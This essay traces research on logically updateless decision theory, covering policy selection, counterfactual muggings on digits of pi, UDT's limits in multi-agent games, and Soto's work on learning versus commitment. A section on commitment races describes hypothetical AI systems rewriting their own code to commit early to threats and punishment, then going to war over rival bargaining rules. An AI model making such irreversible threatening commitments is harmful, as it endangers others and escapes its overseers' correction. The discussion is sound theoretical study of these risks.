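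The algorithm also has to explore by sometimes picking a policy at random, and its list of policies has to grow slowly. Otherwise, the top policy would often be one whose value the market had overestimated. Slow enough growth lets a trader identify the leading policies and bet against them, which corrects the estimates. Demski thought a suitable growth rate very likely existed but did not work it out.

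### Stopping too early or too late

Take the logical counterfactual mugging again, with a digit of pi that is in fact even. At the early stage, let e be the market's probability that the digit is even. If the digit is odd, let a be its probability that an agent that would pay gets the prize, and b its probability that an agent that would refuse gets it. The two policies are then worth

pay: e × (−$100) + (1 − e) × a × $1,000

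refuse: (1 − e) × b × $1,000

Under Omega's real rules a is 1 and b is 0, but the market has to work this out. Here are some invented prices for three possible stopping times:

| Stage | e | a | b | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Selected policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too early | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $200 | $250 | Refuse |
| In between | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | $440 | $10 | Pay |
| Too late | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | −$89 | $0 | Refuse |

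At the first stage, the market's prices don't yet reflect how Omega awards the prize, so paying looks like losing $100 for nothing. Choosing a policy of following the later prices doesn't help, because those prices will reflect the digit as well as Omega's rules, and the agent will refuse to pay. By the last stage, the prices fully reflect the rules, but the market has also computed the digit, so the agent again refuses. The agent pays only if it stops at a stage in between.

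Demski argued that the agent converges to paying as long as the digit is too hard for the market to compute at stage f(n). A slower-growing f extends this to easier digits, but the agent then takes longer to reach sensible policies and has to take stranger possibilities seriously. Demski accepted this as a real trade-off, and thought the worse fault was that the method gives no guidance on choosing f. He called policy selection "just a dirty trick", but said it cleanly solved more problems than any other trick then known.

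Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked in the comments whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and commit to ignoring the coin. Demski replied that the inductor's first prices would be too poor for the agent to recognise a mugging. Information also doesn't divide neatly into facts to ignore and facts to use, so the agent selects a whole policy for responding to what it learns.

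Years later, Richard Ngo suggested in the same comments that an even earlier stage could decide how to use the early one. Demski preferred to rely on human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about. Martín Soto, who had tried something like Ngo's suggestion, pointed out that each extra layer adds protection against learning too much but also gives more power to a very early agent that makes sillier choices.

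The same difficulty arises when the agent asks what would happen if it acted differently. Someone outside a decision problem can imagine putting different agents into it, but for the agent inside, its own action is just one more mathematical fact. Demski suggests that the agent can recover most of the outside view by going back to an early stage, when it did not yet know its action. But the answer depends on which stage it goes back to, and no answer stands out as correct.

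In Troll Bridge, one of Demski's examples, changing f does not help. An agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses only because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent should cross whenever it isn't exploring. But if the early market has a proof that crossing yields 0, the agent will select a policy of staying put. It then crosses only when exploring, so crossing does yield 0.

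The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove "if there is a proof that crossing yields 0, then crossing yields 0". By Löb's theorem, a system like PA that proves a statement of this form also proves its conclusion. The agent therefore proves that crossing yields 0 and stays put from then on. A slow-growing f delays this, but as long as f keeps growing, the market eventually finds the proof. Christiano doubted the argument and suggested checking what happens if a trader with 90 percent of the starting wealth wants to cross. Demski expected such a trader to lose its money as soon as the proof appeared, at least if proved statements go straight to a price of $1, but agreed that someone should check more carefully.

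Policy selection also gives only a weak kind of reflective stability. Demski thought it likely that a selected policy would not need to replace itself with another that runs about as fast, since it could use the inductor to predict what the other policy would do and do the same. But the agent cannot keep thinking about which policy to follow.

### The best average so far

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, from May 2017, proposes a method with no early stage, so nobody has to choose a stopping time. It assumes a solution to the first of the two obstacles Garrabrant had described a month earlier, how to judge actions the agent does not take, and examines whether this makes the second easier.

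The agent faces an endless sequence of decision problems, such as muggings on consecutive digits of pi, and has a finite list of strategies. Before each round, it works out what each strategy B would have earned per round so far:

average of B after n rounds = (U_1 + U_2 + … + U_n) / n, had the agent followed B throughout

The agent keeps its current strategy unless another one's average is higher by more than a small margin ε. Suppose 500 of the first 1,000 digits were even. Always paying would have cost $50,000 and won $500,000, a net average of $450 a round, while always refusing would have earned nothing. In round 1,001, the agent computes the digit, finds that it is even and still pays, because always paying has the higher average.

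The post assumes the most in the phrase "had the agent followed B". It relies on a trusted set of axioms from which one can derive what the agent would have earned under another strategy. It also assumes that each strategy's average converges, and that early mistakes don't affect the long-run average, so any two strategies that eventually agree have the same one.

Under these assumptions, the agent's average also has a limit, which is no more than ε below that of the best strategy on the list. Once the averages have almost stopped moving, the agent can switch only a limited number of times, because each switch requires a lead of more than ε. After the last switch it follows one strategy forever, so its long-run average equals that strategy's. No other strategy can stay more than ε ahead, because the agent would then switch again.

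This guarantee doesn't constrain any single decision. An agent that refuses the first million muggings and pays in all the rest has the same long-run average as one that always pays. The theorem therefore allows either answer on the 10,000th digit or any other single digit.

The answer also depends on which sequence the problem belongs to, even though Omega's request on the 10,000th digit is the same in both. If the sequence contains only the positions where the digit is even, paying averages −$100 a round and the agent learns to refuse. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* compares choosing a sequence to choosing a prior in UDT, and suggests preferring the broader sequence unless there is a reason not to. An agent may be able to do well on several sequences at once, but not if one contains another and they require different answers.

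In the comments, the post's author agreed with a description of averaging as artificial logical uncertainty, and compared it to pretending not to know which problem in the sequence one faces. This pretense makes the puzzle much easier, as does having Omega draw the position at random, but it doesn't help with the case of one fixed digit.

The rule also fails if an early choice has permanent effects, because the agent ignores them. According to the post, probably no one can remove ε or the restriction to finitely many strategies, but eventual convergence to the best strategy is about as good a guarantee as one can hope for under logical uncertainty.

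### All-upside and mixed-upside cases

In early 2018, Demski suggested that researchers had been treating two kinds of updatelessness as one. In "all-upside" cases, the agent benefits from its own choice. In "mixed-upside" cases, it gives something up to benefit another possible version of itself that it no longer believes is real.

The example of an all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Before choosing, the agent can simulate the predictor and see whether the closed box is full. Whatever it sees, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better than taking one. The predictor can't run the agent's full computation, but it can learn that such agents take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that decides early to take only the closed box, using a calculation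 simple enough for the predictor to follow, gets $1 million. Demski had shown in December how policy selection achieves this if the agent selects its policy at a stage the predictor can simulate.

Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside because the agent that pays loses $100, while the $1,000 goes to another version of the agent, in a world where the digit is odd.

A theory can handle the first kind without the second. Demski's example was asymptotic decision theory, which *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes as a proposal for agents with logical inductors that came after simple exploration. An agent using it judges strategies by what they would earn in the current round, so once it knows the digit, it has no reason to pay Omega. Policy selection handles both kinds to some extent, but Demski thought it might be better to handle them separately, with strong guarantees for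 the all-upside cases and weaker ones for the rest.

The reason was that only all-upside cases seemed to carry over from coins to mathematics. In an all-upside case, the better choice stays better however the agent's probabilities shift, whereas whether a mixed-upside gamble is good depends on the prior. Everyone knows which prior to use for a coin, but for a computed fact, each stage of thinking gives a different one. Demski wanted the agent to be updateless enough to pay on a logical coin but not so updateless that it fails to understand the game, and saw no natural line between the two. For example, if the coin is whether some large number is prime, it is unclear how many rules of thumb about primes the agent should apply before it decides.

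The agent's decision can change more than once as it learns about the number. Say the number has 100 digits. If it is composite, Omega asks for $100, and if it is prime, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been composite. Paying is worthwhile if the probability of a prime is above 1 in 101, or about 0.99 percent. About 1 in 230 numbers of this size is prime, or 0.43 percent, so an agent that knows only this refuses. When the agent notices that the number is odd, the probability doubles to about 0.87 percent, and it still refuses. When the agent finds that the number is not divisible by 3 either, the probability rises to about 1.3 percent, and it pays. If a full test then shows that the number is composite, the agent would refuse again.

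One commenter suggested that the agent could avoid choosing a stage by using its uncertainty about how Omega came to pick the statement it offers a mugging on, such as whether the second prime number is 4. Demski first objected that reflective consistency requires the agent to use its own prior, so it shouldn't give up $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world it considers incredibly unlikely just because Omega thinks that world likely. The commenter agreed that the agent probably shouldn't pay over the second prime, barring some dramatic editing of its mind. Demski then allowed that if Omega is equally likely to pick true and false statements, paying even over an obvious contradiction could make sense as part of a policy that does well on average.

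Another commenter thought it was a mistake to give up on mixed-upside cases, because an agent that expects a mugging would rewrite itself to pay. The commenter argued that studying a reflectively inconsistent theory was a waste of time, since an AI would not keep one for long. Demski replied that reflective consistency and logical uncertainty might be incompatible, in which case researchers would need another way to get what they had wanted from reflective consistency.

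The same commenter then tried to build an agent that pays, using proofs of limited length. The agent searches short proofs, the predictor searches medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate the agent, and only a long proof settles the coin. The agent does pay, but for the poor reason that paying is the only option it can evaluate. It cannot prove that settling the coin takes a long proof, so as far as it knows, a medium-length proof might show that Omega never asks for money. The predictor could then prove that any agent would pay if asked, and would reward every agent. The agent therefore finds no proof of what refusing would earn.

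Demski answered that a logical inductor could guess from experience that a coin is hard. The commenter replied that, in that case, not much was left to solve. The agent could think for a short, fixed time about which successor would earn the most on average, then hand over to it. It would choose a successor that computes the digit for a straight bet on a digit of pi, and one that pays for a counterfactual mugging. The commenter conceded that nobody knew what form the successor would take in general. Demski responded that an inductor that has run for only a short time may have bad beliefs and choose a terrible successor, and that a theory should give some guidance on how long is long enough.

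## Doubts within the program, 2018 to 2019

These exchanges mostly assumed that an agent should pay Omega over a digit of pi, although no one could say how. A 2018 post that grew out of a discussion with Demski challenged this assumption. It revisited universal inductors, which are logical inductors that start with no axioms, and concluded that one of them does well in the mugging without being updateless about the digit.

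The stakes are smaller here. Omega looks at a distant binary digit of pi. If it is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays $2 to an agent that would have paid had the digit been 0. An agent that gives probability p to the digit being 1 values a policy of paying at

p × $2 − (1 − p) × $1

which is more than nothing whenever p is above one third.

Suppose the agent uses the limit of a universal inductor, meaning the probabilities its prices settle on after unlimited running time, and conditions it on a long run of pi's earlier digits. Those probabilities already reflect the value of the distant digit. The 2018 post treats this knowledge as an advantage, whereas *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* had treated it as a defect. If the digit is 1, p is close to 1, so the agent adopts the policy of paying, collects $2, and never has to hand over the dollar.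 If it ever sees a 0 there, it will conclude that it is inside Omega's hypothetical, where it loses no real money by paying. If the digit is 0, p is close to 0 and the agent refuses. With 0 and 1 equally likely, this agent averages $1 a game, while one that always pays averages 50 cents.

Nesov had rejected much the same plan in 2009, arguing that Omega would first alter the agent's program so that it computed the wrong digit.

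### Changing one digit of pi

The post replies that Omega has no clean way to make the alteration. Some questions of this kind plainly make no sense. If an agent chooses its policy using the singular value decomposition, a way of factoring any matrix, nobody can sensibly ask what the agent would do if matrices had no such decomposition. A distant digit of pi looks more harmless, and Nesov had defended changing it, arguing that a remote digit affects little else in a mind.

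The digits of pi affect a great deal in a universal inductor, whose prices depend on traders following every efficient pattern. Some traders compute pi by well-known methods and others by methods nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted numbers, so reading their code does not reveal what they are computing. Others estimate the digits by random sampling, or keep checking themselves and return an error if anyone has tampered with a bit. A group of traders could also make the price of a rarely traded sentence encode the digits, and another trader could read them from that price.

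Omega would have to find and change all of these. For example, two different series can both add up to pi. If Omega changes the result of only one, the agent can see that they disagree. If Omega changes both, it has to tamper with the additions and divisions that make up the series, then with everything else that relies on addition and division, and eventually with all of mathematics.

Omega could change only the most obvious computations of the digit and then simulate the agent, whose beliefs would be inconsistent. An agent that knew how Omega did this would want to rewrite itself to pay exactly when its beliefs showed signs of the tampering. But this works only if Omega simulates the rewritten agent. Omega might instead reason that, had the digit been 0, the agent would have learned this before the game began and rewritten itself to refuse. Omega would then pay nothing.

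### Is the game fair?

If Omega's surgery is only partial, the prize can depend on how an agent is built. Suppose there are two inductors, A and B, and the digit is actually 1. Most of the money in A's market belongs to traders that Omega's surgery misses because they compute pi in disguised ways. Most of the money in B's market belongs to traders that the surgery does change. When Omega imagines that the digit is 0, A still believes it is 1 and would pay, while B believes it is 0 and would refuse. Only A gets the prize, though the two may have behaved identically in every situation that can really occur.

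This makes the problem unfair by the usual standard, since the payoff depends on how the agent thinks rather than what it does. The post compares it to being rewarded for what you would do if you believed the moon was about to hit the Earth. You probably have no control over that version of yourself, so failing to control it is hardly a flaw in a decision theory.

I think this charge succeeds against the digit-of-pi story as Nesov first told it. Dai had objected in 2009 that the result of the surgery depends on how Omega happens to carry it out, and A and B show the monetary consequences. Two commenters gave reasons to doubt that the charge succeeds against logical updatelessness in general.

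One critic pointed out that no inductor can predict a digit too distant to compute efficiently, and that the puzzle was always about questions the agent cannot settle in advance. This is true of any real agent, since the post's calculation uses the limit of the inductor, which no computer can reach. The entanglement argument still applies, though, because an agent that has computed the digit by the time Omega asks is also hard to alter cleanly.

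The other commenter described a mugging that needs no surgery:

1. At an early time, nobody has enough computing power to learn anything about the parity of some digit of pi. Omega estimates how likely the agent is to pay $1 later if the digit turns out to be odd, and writes this probability down.
2. Later, everyone can compute the digit. If it is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with the probability it wrote down.
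3. If it is odd, the agent may pay Omega $1 or keep it.

Omega makes an ordinary forecast about a question that is still open to it, so it never has to imagine false mathematics. If it forecasts well, an agent that would pay expects ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50, and one that would refuse expects nothing. Omega treats inductors A and B the same here, as long as they would do the same thing on an odd digit. Yet an agent that has computed an odd digit and updated on it will keep its dollar, which its earlier self would have wanted to prevent. The conflict between the earlier and later selves remains, so the unfairness charge cannot remove it.

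The 2018 post accepts that an agent could handle hard cases by fixing a policy early or rewriting itself. But it argues that no principled theory supports doing so, because such a theory would have to describe false mathematical worlds, and there are none. A defender can answer that the theory only has to describe what a limited reasoner believed before it did the computation, and those beliefs do exist. This still leaves the old problem of deciding which of the reasoner's earlier beliefs to use.

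### When it pays to look

The post also disputes the argument from reflective stability, according to which an agent that learns will want to bind its later self. It argues that the earlier self should sometimes want the later one to learn first, even when a mugging is coming.

Suppose a coin-like bit will decide a mugging. The agent gains $2 on a 1 if it is the kind of agent that pays $1 on a 0. Before the game it may look at an auxiliary bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the deciding bit 75 percent of the time. Always paying earns

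½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50

If the auxiliary bit is 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If it is 0, the same policy is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, and the agent does better to refuse. Paying only when the auxiliary bit is 1 therefore earns

½ × $1.25 + ½ × $0 = $0.625

so looking is worth 12.5 cents.

The advantage depends on how Omega constructs its hypothetical. When the deciding bit is really 1, Omega has to ask what the agent would do on a 0, and it must put something in the place of the auxiliary bit. The sums above assume that it leaves the bit as it really is. If it always imagines a 0 there instead, the values change:

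| Policy | Omega keeps the real auxiliary bit | Omega always imagines a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if the auxiliary bit is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |
| Pay only if the auxiliary bit is 0 | −$0.125 | $0.625 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

In the right-hand column, an agent that looks, updates and only then chooses will end up with nothing. If it sees a 1, its answer no longer affects the prize, so it refuses. If it sees a 0, the prize has become too unlikely to be worth the dollar, and it refuses again. It should have chosen its policy before looking, as the post recommends for this version. (The best policy still uses the auxiliary bit, but the other way round.)

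The post generalises the favourable case. Let x be the information the agent can look at, y the facts that the predictor varies, and π a policy for responding to y. If the reward R depends only on π and y, then

average over x of ( max over π of E[ R(π, y) | x ] ) ≥ max over π of E[ R(π, y) ]

The left side is what the agent expects if it looks at x before choosing a policy, and the right side is what it expects if it chooses without looking. Looking can't lower the expected value, because the agent can ignore x and use the policy it would have picked without it. This is the standard proof that free information is never harmful, with policies in place of actions. The proof assumes classical probability, so it doesn't strictly apply to logical inductors.

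An agent should therefore update on everything that the predictor's hypothetical holds fixed, and choose a policy for the rest. This helps somewhat with Demski's puzzle about a large number that may be prime, where it was unclear how many rules of thumb to apply before deciding. If Omega imagines that a composite number is prime, it can hold fixed the fact that the number is odd, so the agent may update on that fact, but it has to change the number's smallest factor, so the agent should not update on what that factor is.

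But this advice conflicts with the entanglement argument. If changing one digit means changing all of mathematics, then the hypothetical holds no mathematical fact fixed, and the theorem never applies to a logical coin. If the hypothetical does hold some facts fixed, Omega must have a way of changing a digit without changing everything else. Both arguments can be used together only against predictors that alter programs crudely, and an agent then has to know how crudely a predictor alters them.

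The post concludes that these problems are about controlling what the predictor computes and have little to do with caring about impossible worlds. It also finds a flaw in Benson-Tilsen's picture of an agent whose care for each world stays fixed. When an updateless agent considers a policy, it drops every world in which it follows a different policy and rescales how much it cares about the rest, so its care for each world changes, but only once.

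### Moving first in every game

Demski's own doubts went further. Demski had mostly treated UDT as the ideal and other decision theories as things to study until somebody extended UDT beyond simple cases, but by June 2019 suspected that UDT was wrong in spirit, because it had failed to extend to either computation or other agents.

The problem with computation was already familiar, and policy selection, Demski's 2017 workaround, had not removed it. For such a method to work well, the agent's early beliefs would at least have to reflect how bad they are, so that the agent would wait.

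UDT makes clear sense when a single agent plays against chance. Demski argued that when other agents are present, a UDT agent competes to be the "most meta", which in effect means it wants the option of moving first in every game. It wants to settle how it will use information before it looks at any, and to announce binding rules before anyone else does, so that the others have to adapt to it. It also wants to know exactly how they would adapt.

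Against agents that update, this works well. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. Here are some illustrative payoffs, with Ann's first and Ben's second:

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Ann throws her steering wheel out of the window and Ben sees it, he has to choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10. He swerves, and Ann gets 1. An updateless agent doesn't need to throw out its wheel, because it can follow a policy of going straight whatever it learns about Ben. If Ben can work this out, he faces the same choice as if he had seen the wheel thrown out.

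When two agents are both updateless, neither can move ahead of the other. Each tries to understand the other's behaviour as a function of its own, without updating on what it finds. Demski called this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each agent must choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing a single action, and the race leaves less time to do it. The policy must also be simple enough for the other agent to predict.

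A little arithmetic shows how the race can leave both drivers worse off. Suppose each can commit to going straight before seeing whether the other has committed. A driver who hasn't committed swerves on seeing that the other has, and two drivers who both wait will both swerve. If q is the probability that the other driver commits, then

commit: (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q

wait: (1 − q) × 0 + q × (−1) = −q

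Committing is better as long as the other driver commits less than 10 percent of the time, so each driver has a reason to start if the other never does it. The two options are equally good when both drivers commit 10 percent of the time. They then crash in one game out of a hundred, and each expects to lose 0.1. If neither ever committed, each would get 0.

### Coordinating without looking

UDT agents were supposed to do better than this by recognising each other and settling on a cooperative outcome, which Demski calls a handshake. Existing models of handshakes covered only special cases or needed unrealistic assumptions.

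Demski suspected that what was missing was learning. Most accounts of how players reach a stable outcome have them play repeatedly, in reality or in imagination, until each can anticipate the other. An updateless agent disregards this experience. It resembles someone who must coordinate with a stranger by writing down an answer without seeing the stranger's.

Even agents that reason by proof seem to learn in some sense. FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would rather cooperate than both defect. One standard way of calculating FairBot's behaviour goes in rounds, and counts a statement as proved if it has been true in every previous round. Viewed as a repeated game, this makes FairBot cooperate until the other player defects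 once and then never cooperate again, a strategy game theorists call Grim Trigger. Demski offered the analogy as an intuition, not a proof. It isn't encouraging, because repeated games have many stable outcomes and some are terrible for everyone.

The same objection applies to moral theories that ask people to agree on principles behind a veil of ignorance, before they know who they will be. A single agent can coordinate with itself this way because all its possible selves started from one prior, but two agents have no such prior in common. People's beliefs tend to agree in practice only because they have learned from the same world, and the veil takes that learning away.

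In the 2019 critique, Demski described the resulting position as awkward. Refusing to update on observations still seemed right, and refusing to update on computations no longer did, yet Demski thought there should be no sharp line between the two. One way out might be to give up a fixed prior and have the agent learn to be updateless by aiming for good results on the problems that UDT gets right. Demski did not know whether that would help agents coordinate.

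Slepnev doubted that the game-theory half of the complaint was fair to UDT, arguing that there is no best player of multiplayer games because the best way to play depends on who else is playing. Another commenter specified that if a game has several equilibria (outcomes where no player gains by changing strategy alone) and the players aim for different ones, no strategy is best against everybody. Demski accepted this, but said that theory can at least identify the best choice given an agent's beliefs in a single-agent problem. Demski wanted it to do the same when the environment contains other agents, without special rules for them. Slepnev replied that game theory already has no such rules, since it applies equally well to lizards that have three competing mating strategies and do not reason at all.

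### How thinking can weaken an agent

Dai agreed with most of this diagnosis and argued that any decision theory people devise may have a flaw that other agents can exploit, perhaps in how it negotiates or how quickly it makes commitments. Dai therefore thought an AI should look for better decision theories before it applies one at full power. Dai also thought it potentially dangerous to put superhuman amounts of computation into anything except philosophy, at least until that philosophical work recommends something else.

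A commenter objected that nobody can exploit an agent for thinking more. In the game of Chicken, UDT swerves for a madman who will never swerve. But if a clever opponent turns into a madman to exploit this, UDT's decision also affects what the opponent chose while still sane. By being willing to crash, UDT can make the plan unprofitable, so the opponent will never carry it out.

The reply was that this requires logical updatelessness, which nobody knew how to build. The commenter had described UDT as an agent that searches for proofs of what each action would earn. Suppose a person plays Chicken against such an agent, which has far more computing power and can simulate the person completely. With the payoffs above, the person can reason that if they go straight, the agent will prove that they do, compare −1 with −10, and swerve. So the person goes straight and gets 1. The commenter admitted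 that the person beats the agent here, and credited this to the person's confidence that the agent's axioms are consistent.

The agent loses because it can predict the person's choice. It treats that choice as a settled fact and responds to it, as the agent in Slepnev's game did when it foresaw that the human would write 9. A driver who couldn't simulate anyone would be harder to exploit. To avoid this, the agent would have to prove that the person goes straight and then choose as though that were still open, as it would with a digit of pi. Even if nobody exploits the agent's extra thinking, it makes the agent harder to predict, so others who would have liked to cooperate may be unable to rely on it.

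### Commitment races

Two months after Demski's critique, Kokotajlo (2019) named the danger in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. Kokotajlo claims that consequentialists, agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions, can race to commit as early as possible, and that commitments made too early are sometimes disastrous. Kokotajlo describes such agents as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and give in to credible threats, however those threats came about. Concern for reputation usually restrains this behavior, but not when the stakes are high enough.

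"Early" here depends on what an agent has learned about the others when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that commits on Friday without having thought about its rival can count as earlier than one that studied the rival on Monday and adapted to what it found. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it soon. Because they aren't logically omniscient, each must decide how long to think about game theory and other programs before it commits. If others can follow its reasoning, it can't bluff, and any further thought risks revealing a commitment that it will then have to obey.

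Kokotajlo's example involves two AI systems that each think briefly and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. The first regards it as bullying to demand more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The second uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Both rules are respectable, but they often give different divisions. Suppose the first system can get up to 60 units. The second can have 60 as long as the first takes no more than 30, and beyond that each extra unit for the first costs the second 2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 40 each, while the Nash solution gives the first system 30 and the second 60. When they meet, many years after making their commitments, the first insists on 40 and the second on 60, and they go to war because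 both demands can't be met.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems could make this mistake, although people can already foresee the outcome, because the pressure to commit early is also a pressure to commit before becoming wise. The agents would collectively benefit from learning more first, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. This pressure may also make Dai's advice to do the philosophy first hard to follow, since an AI that spends a long time on philosophy would commit after the others.

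Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, so AI systems might not either. Kokotajlo thinks this comparison understates the risk. A person can rarely make a lifelong vow on a whim, but a program can do it by editing its code. Victims may also find it harder to retaliate against a powerful AI, and concern for its reputation may restrain it less. People also do fight costly wars, especially where no higher authority governs them.

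A third objection is that any AI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for so many other bad arguments that it could never be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it. I find the objection weaker than it sounds, because the argument for committing has some merit. In the Chicken example above, committing is the better choice for a driver who thinks the other driver is unlikely to commit.

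Kokotajlo was tentative about these claims and not certain that the problem was a big one, but in a note added in September 2020 called it one of the most important things to be thinking about. Kokotajlo had first heard of updatelessness a few years before the 2019 post and resolved to be updateless from then on, but by 2019 was glad that people cannot really bind themselves that way.

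## The trade-off between learning and commitment, 2023 to 2024

In September 2023, Dai took stock of UDT. Dai listed seven problems that it raises or leaves unsolved, and judged most of them wide open. Logical updatelessness was among them, because nobody had made even the most obvious version of it work. Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track, and suggested that MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting this work as showing that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, instead of as a clear advance. (Dai then softened the criticism, since in the early days UDT had looked like an advance.)

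The list also included logical counterfactuals and the question of how people, who can't read their own source code, should reason about the links between their choices and other people's. Another item was a puzzle about who would want to adopt UDT at all. Pair agents at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Suppose nine agents in ten follow UDT and cooperate, because they expect other UDT agents to choose as they do. The rest follow CDT and defect, and nobody can tell which agents are which. On average they get

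UDT agent: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

CDT agent: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

The CDT agents do not want to become more like UDT agents. This weakens one of the main arguments for UDT, that agents with other decision theories would rewrite themselves to resemble UDT agents. Slepnev replied that the game favours whichever group is smaller. Dai pointed out that a few UDT agents among many CDT agents would gain nothing, so the decision theory seems to matter.

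### Agents that haggle

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, agreed that the problems were open but thought Dai had drawn the wrong conclusion. Kosoy granted that the old formal versions of UDT were wrong, but Kosoy's research on infra-Bayesianism seemed to support the intuition behind UDT and many of its recommendations.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. For example, a hypothesis might contain every distribution in which a coin's probability of heads is between 40 and 60 percent. The agent then evaluates a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails using the 40 percent figure, so the bet is worth 0.4 × $10 − 0.6 × $10 = −$2. Because a hypothesis can leave some probabilities unspecified, the agent can learn about a world too complicated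 to model fully, including one that contains other agents.

Kosoy's answer to the puzzle about cooperation was an unpublished idea called infra-Bayesian haggling. Each agent starts by demanding the best payoff it could get, then gradually lowers its demand. Once a group of agents can guarantee every member's current demand, the group fixes its strategy, and any remaining agents continue haggling.

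In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma above, both players start by demanding a payoff of 5, which neither can secure. If they lower their demands at the same pace, they meet at 3 and both cooperate. A player who lowers its demand more slowly does better. For example, if one player still demands 4 when the other has dropped to 1.5, they can toss a coin to decide whether both cooperate or the slower player defects alone. On average, the slower player then gets (3 + 5)/2 = 4 and the other gets (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. A CDT agent choosing a new decision procedure would therefore want to lower its demand slowly, but not so slowly that it never reached an agreement.

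The pace depends partly on the agent's prior, and Kosoy argued that no prior is best. In a game of Chicken against a rock that always goes straight, any sane agent swerves, so the rock gets the better result. If one ideal theory fixed the outcome of every game, two agents that followed it would have to get equal results against each other. The rock would then do better against one of these agents than the other agent would.

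Kosoy retracted some claims about haggling while writing them up, including a suggestion that the outcome is always efficient. Dai found the account plausible if the mathematics worked out, but thought there was a good chance that such an early approach would get stuck on some hard problem. Dai also said it would be unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary. Kosoy replied that the choice has to be partly subjective, because an agent does well in the kinds of universe that its prior favours.

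### Which facts to update on

Martín Soto, who trained in mathematics and logic, worked with Demski on logical updatelessness that summer. They met through PIBBSS, a programme that brings people from other fields into AI safety research. PIBBSS scheduled Soto's talk on the results for 22 September (PIBBSS, 2023). Soto and Demski wrote a technical report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, with Alex Appel, according to *Martín Soto CV*.

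The researchers wanted an algorithm with several loosely defined properties, and wanted to know which of these properties conflict. They built their framework on logical inductors, so that the agent's mathematical beliefs improve as it computes. In this framework, many participants together improve a single data structure, which the agent uses to make decisions. *Retrospective*, by the programme's organisers, Nora and Dusan, reports that the resulting algorithm had many of the properties but lacked some important ones.

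Soto and Demski started out hoping for both a tiling result and an agent that benefits from what it learns. A tiling result is a proof that the agent would never need to make commitments, which is close to proving that it is reflectively stable. Soto came to think that they could not have both, because the only way to guarantee stability is for the agent to keep choosing by the same prior forever.

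The framework left open which information the agent should update on. Demski's policy selection already had a similar free parameter, f(n), the early stage at which the agent fixes its policy. But stages run in a single order from earlier to later, and sets of facts do not. With two facts, an agent can update on neither, either one, or both, and updating only on the first makes it no more or less updateless overall than updating only on the second. With twenty facts, there are about a million combinations to choose from.

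Soto thought real agents come closer to "slow-learning policy selection", in which a small agent that thinks briefly recommends policies to a big agent that thinks for much longer. The small agent also learns, but far more slowly than the big one. If it recommends paying Omega, the big agent keeps paying for a long time, though the small agent may eventually change its mind. Soto believed that any problem this method can't solve is unsolvable in principle.

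### Learn everything, then decide

In February 2024, Soto argued that the conflict comes from combining learning with strategic interaction rather than from any particular framework. Learning a digit of pi can help an agent in situations it can't yet foresee. But once its actions depend on the digit, the version of the agent that would have found it even and the version that would have found it odd no longer act together, so the agent loses Omega's prize.

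If the agent could foresee every use of the digit, there would be no conflict. An agent that knew the digit would matter only in a mugging and in a television quiz could compute it for the quiz, answer, and then forget the digit, or it could commit to paying in the mugging. Real agents seldom know what they will face, or even which facts they might learn.

The obvious solution is for the agent to learn everything and then decide which facts to use. Suppose it has computed the digit, found an 8, and must decide whether to use that fact when it answers Omega. There are two ways to make the decision:

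- It can take the parity into account. It then sees that paying would lose $100 for nothing, decides to use the fact, and refuses. Omega can predict this, so the agent would have won nothing on an odd digit either.
- It can leave the parity out. It then reaches the same decision whatever the digit is, which makes it updateless about the digit.

The agent could also use some of its other knowledge to decide, but then it has to determine whether it should have used that knowledge. Soto concluded that the problem recurs at a higher level.

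The same thing happens without Omega in games such as Chicken, where it leads to commitment races.

Soto considered the failure to find a solution only weak evidence that none exists, and gave more weight to understanding why the attempts fail. An agent might still notice that discoveries in some areas are usually safe to act on. Unpublished results by Diffractor suggested that good updateless policies are not so hard to compute if the world contains few facts that are harmful to learn. Soto thought methods suited to our actual circumstances might greatly reduce the problem, even if no method works for every prior.

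### Knowing a fact without acting on it

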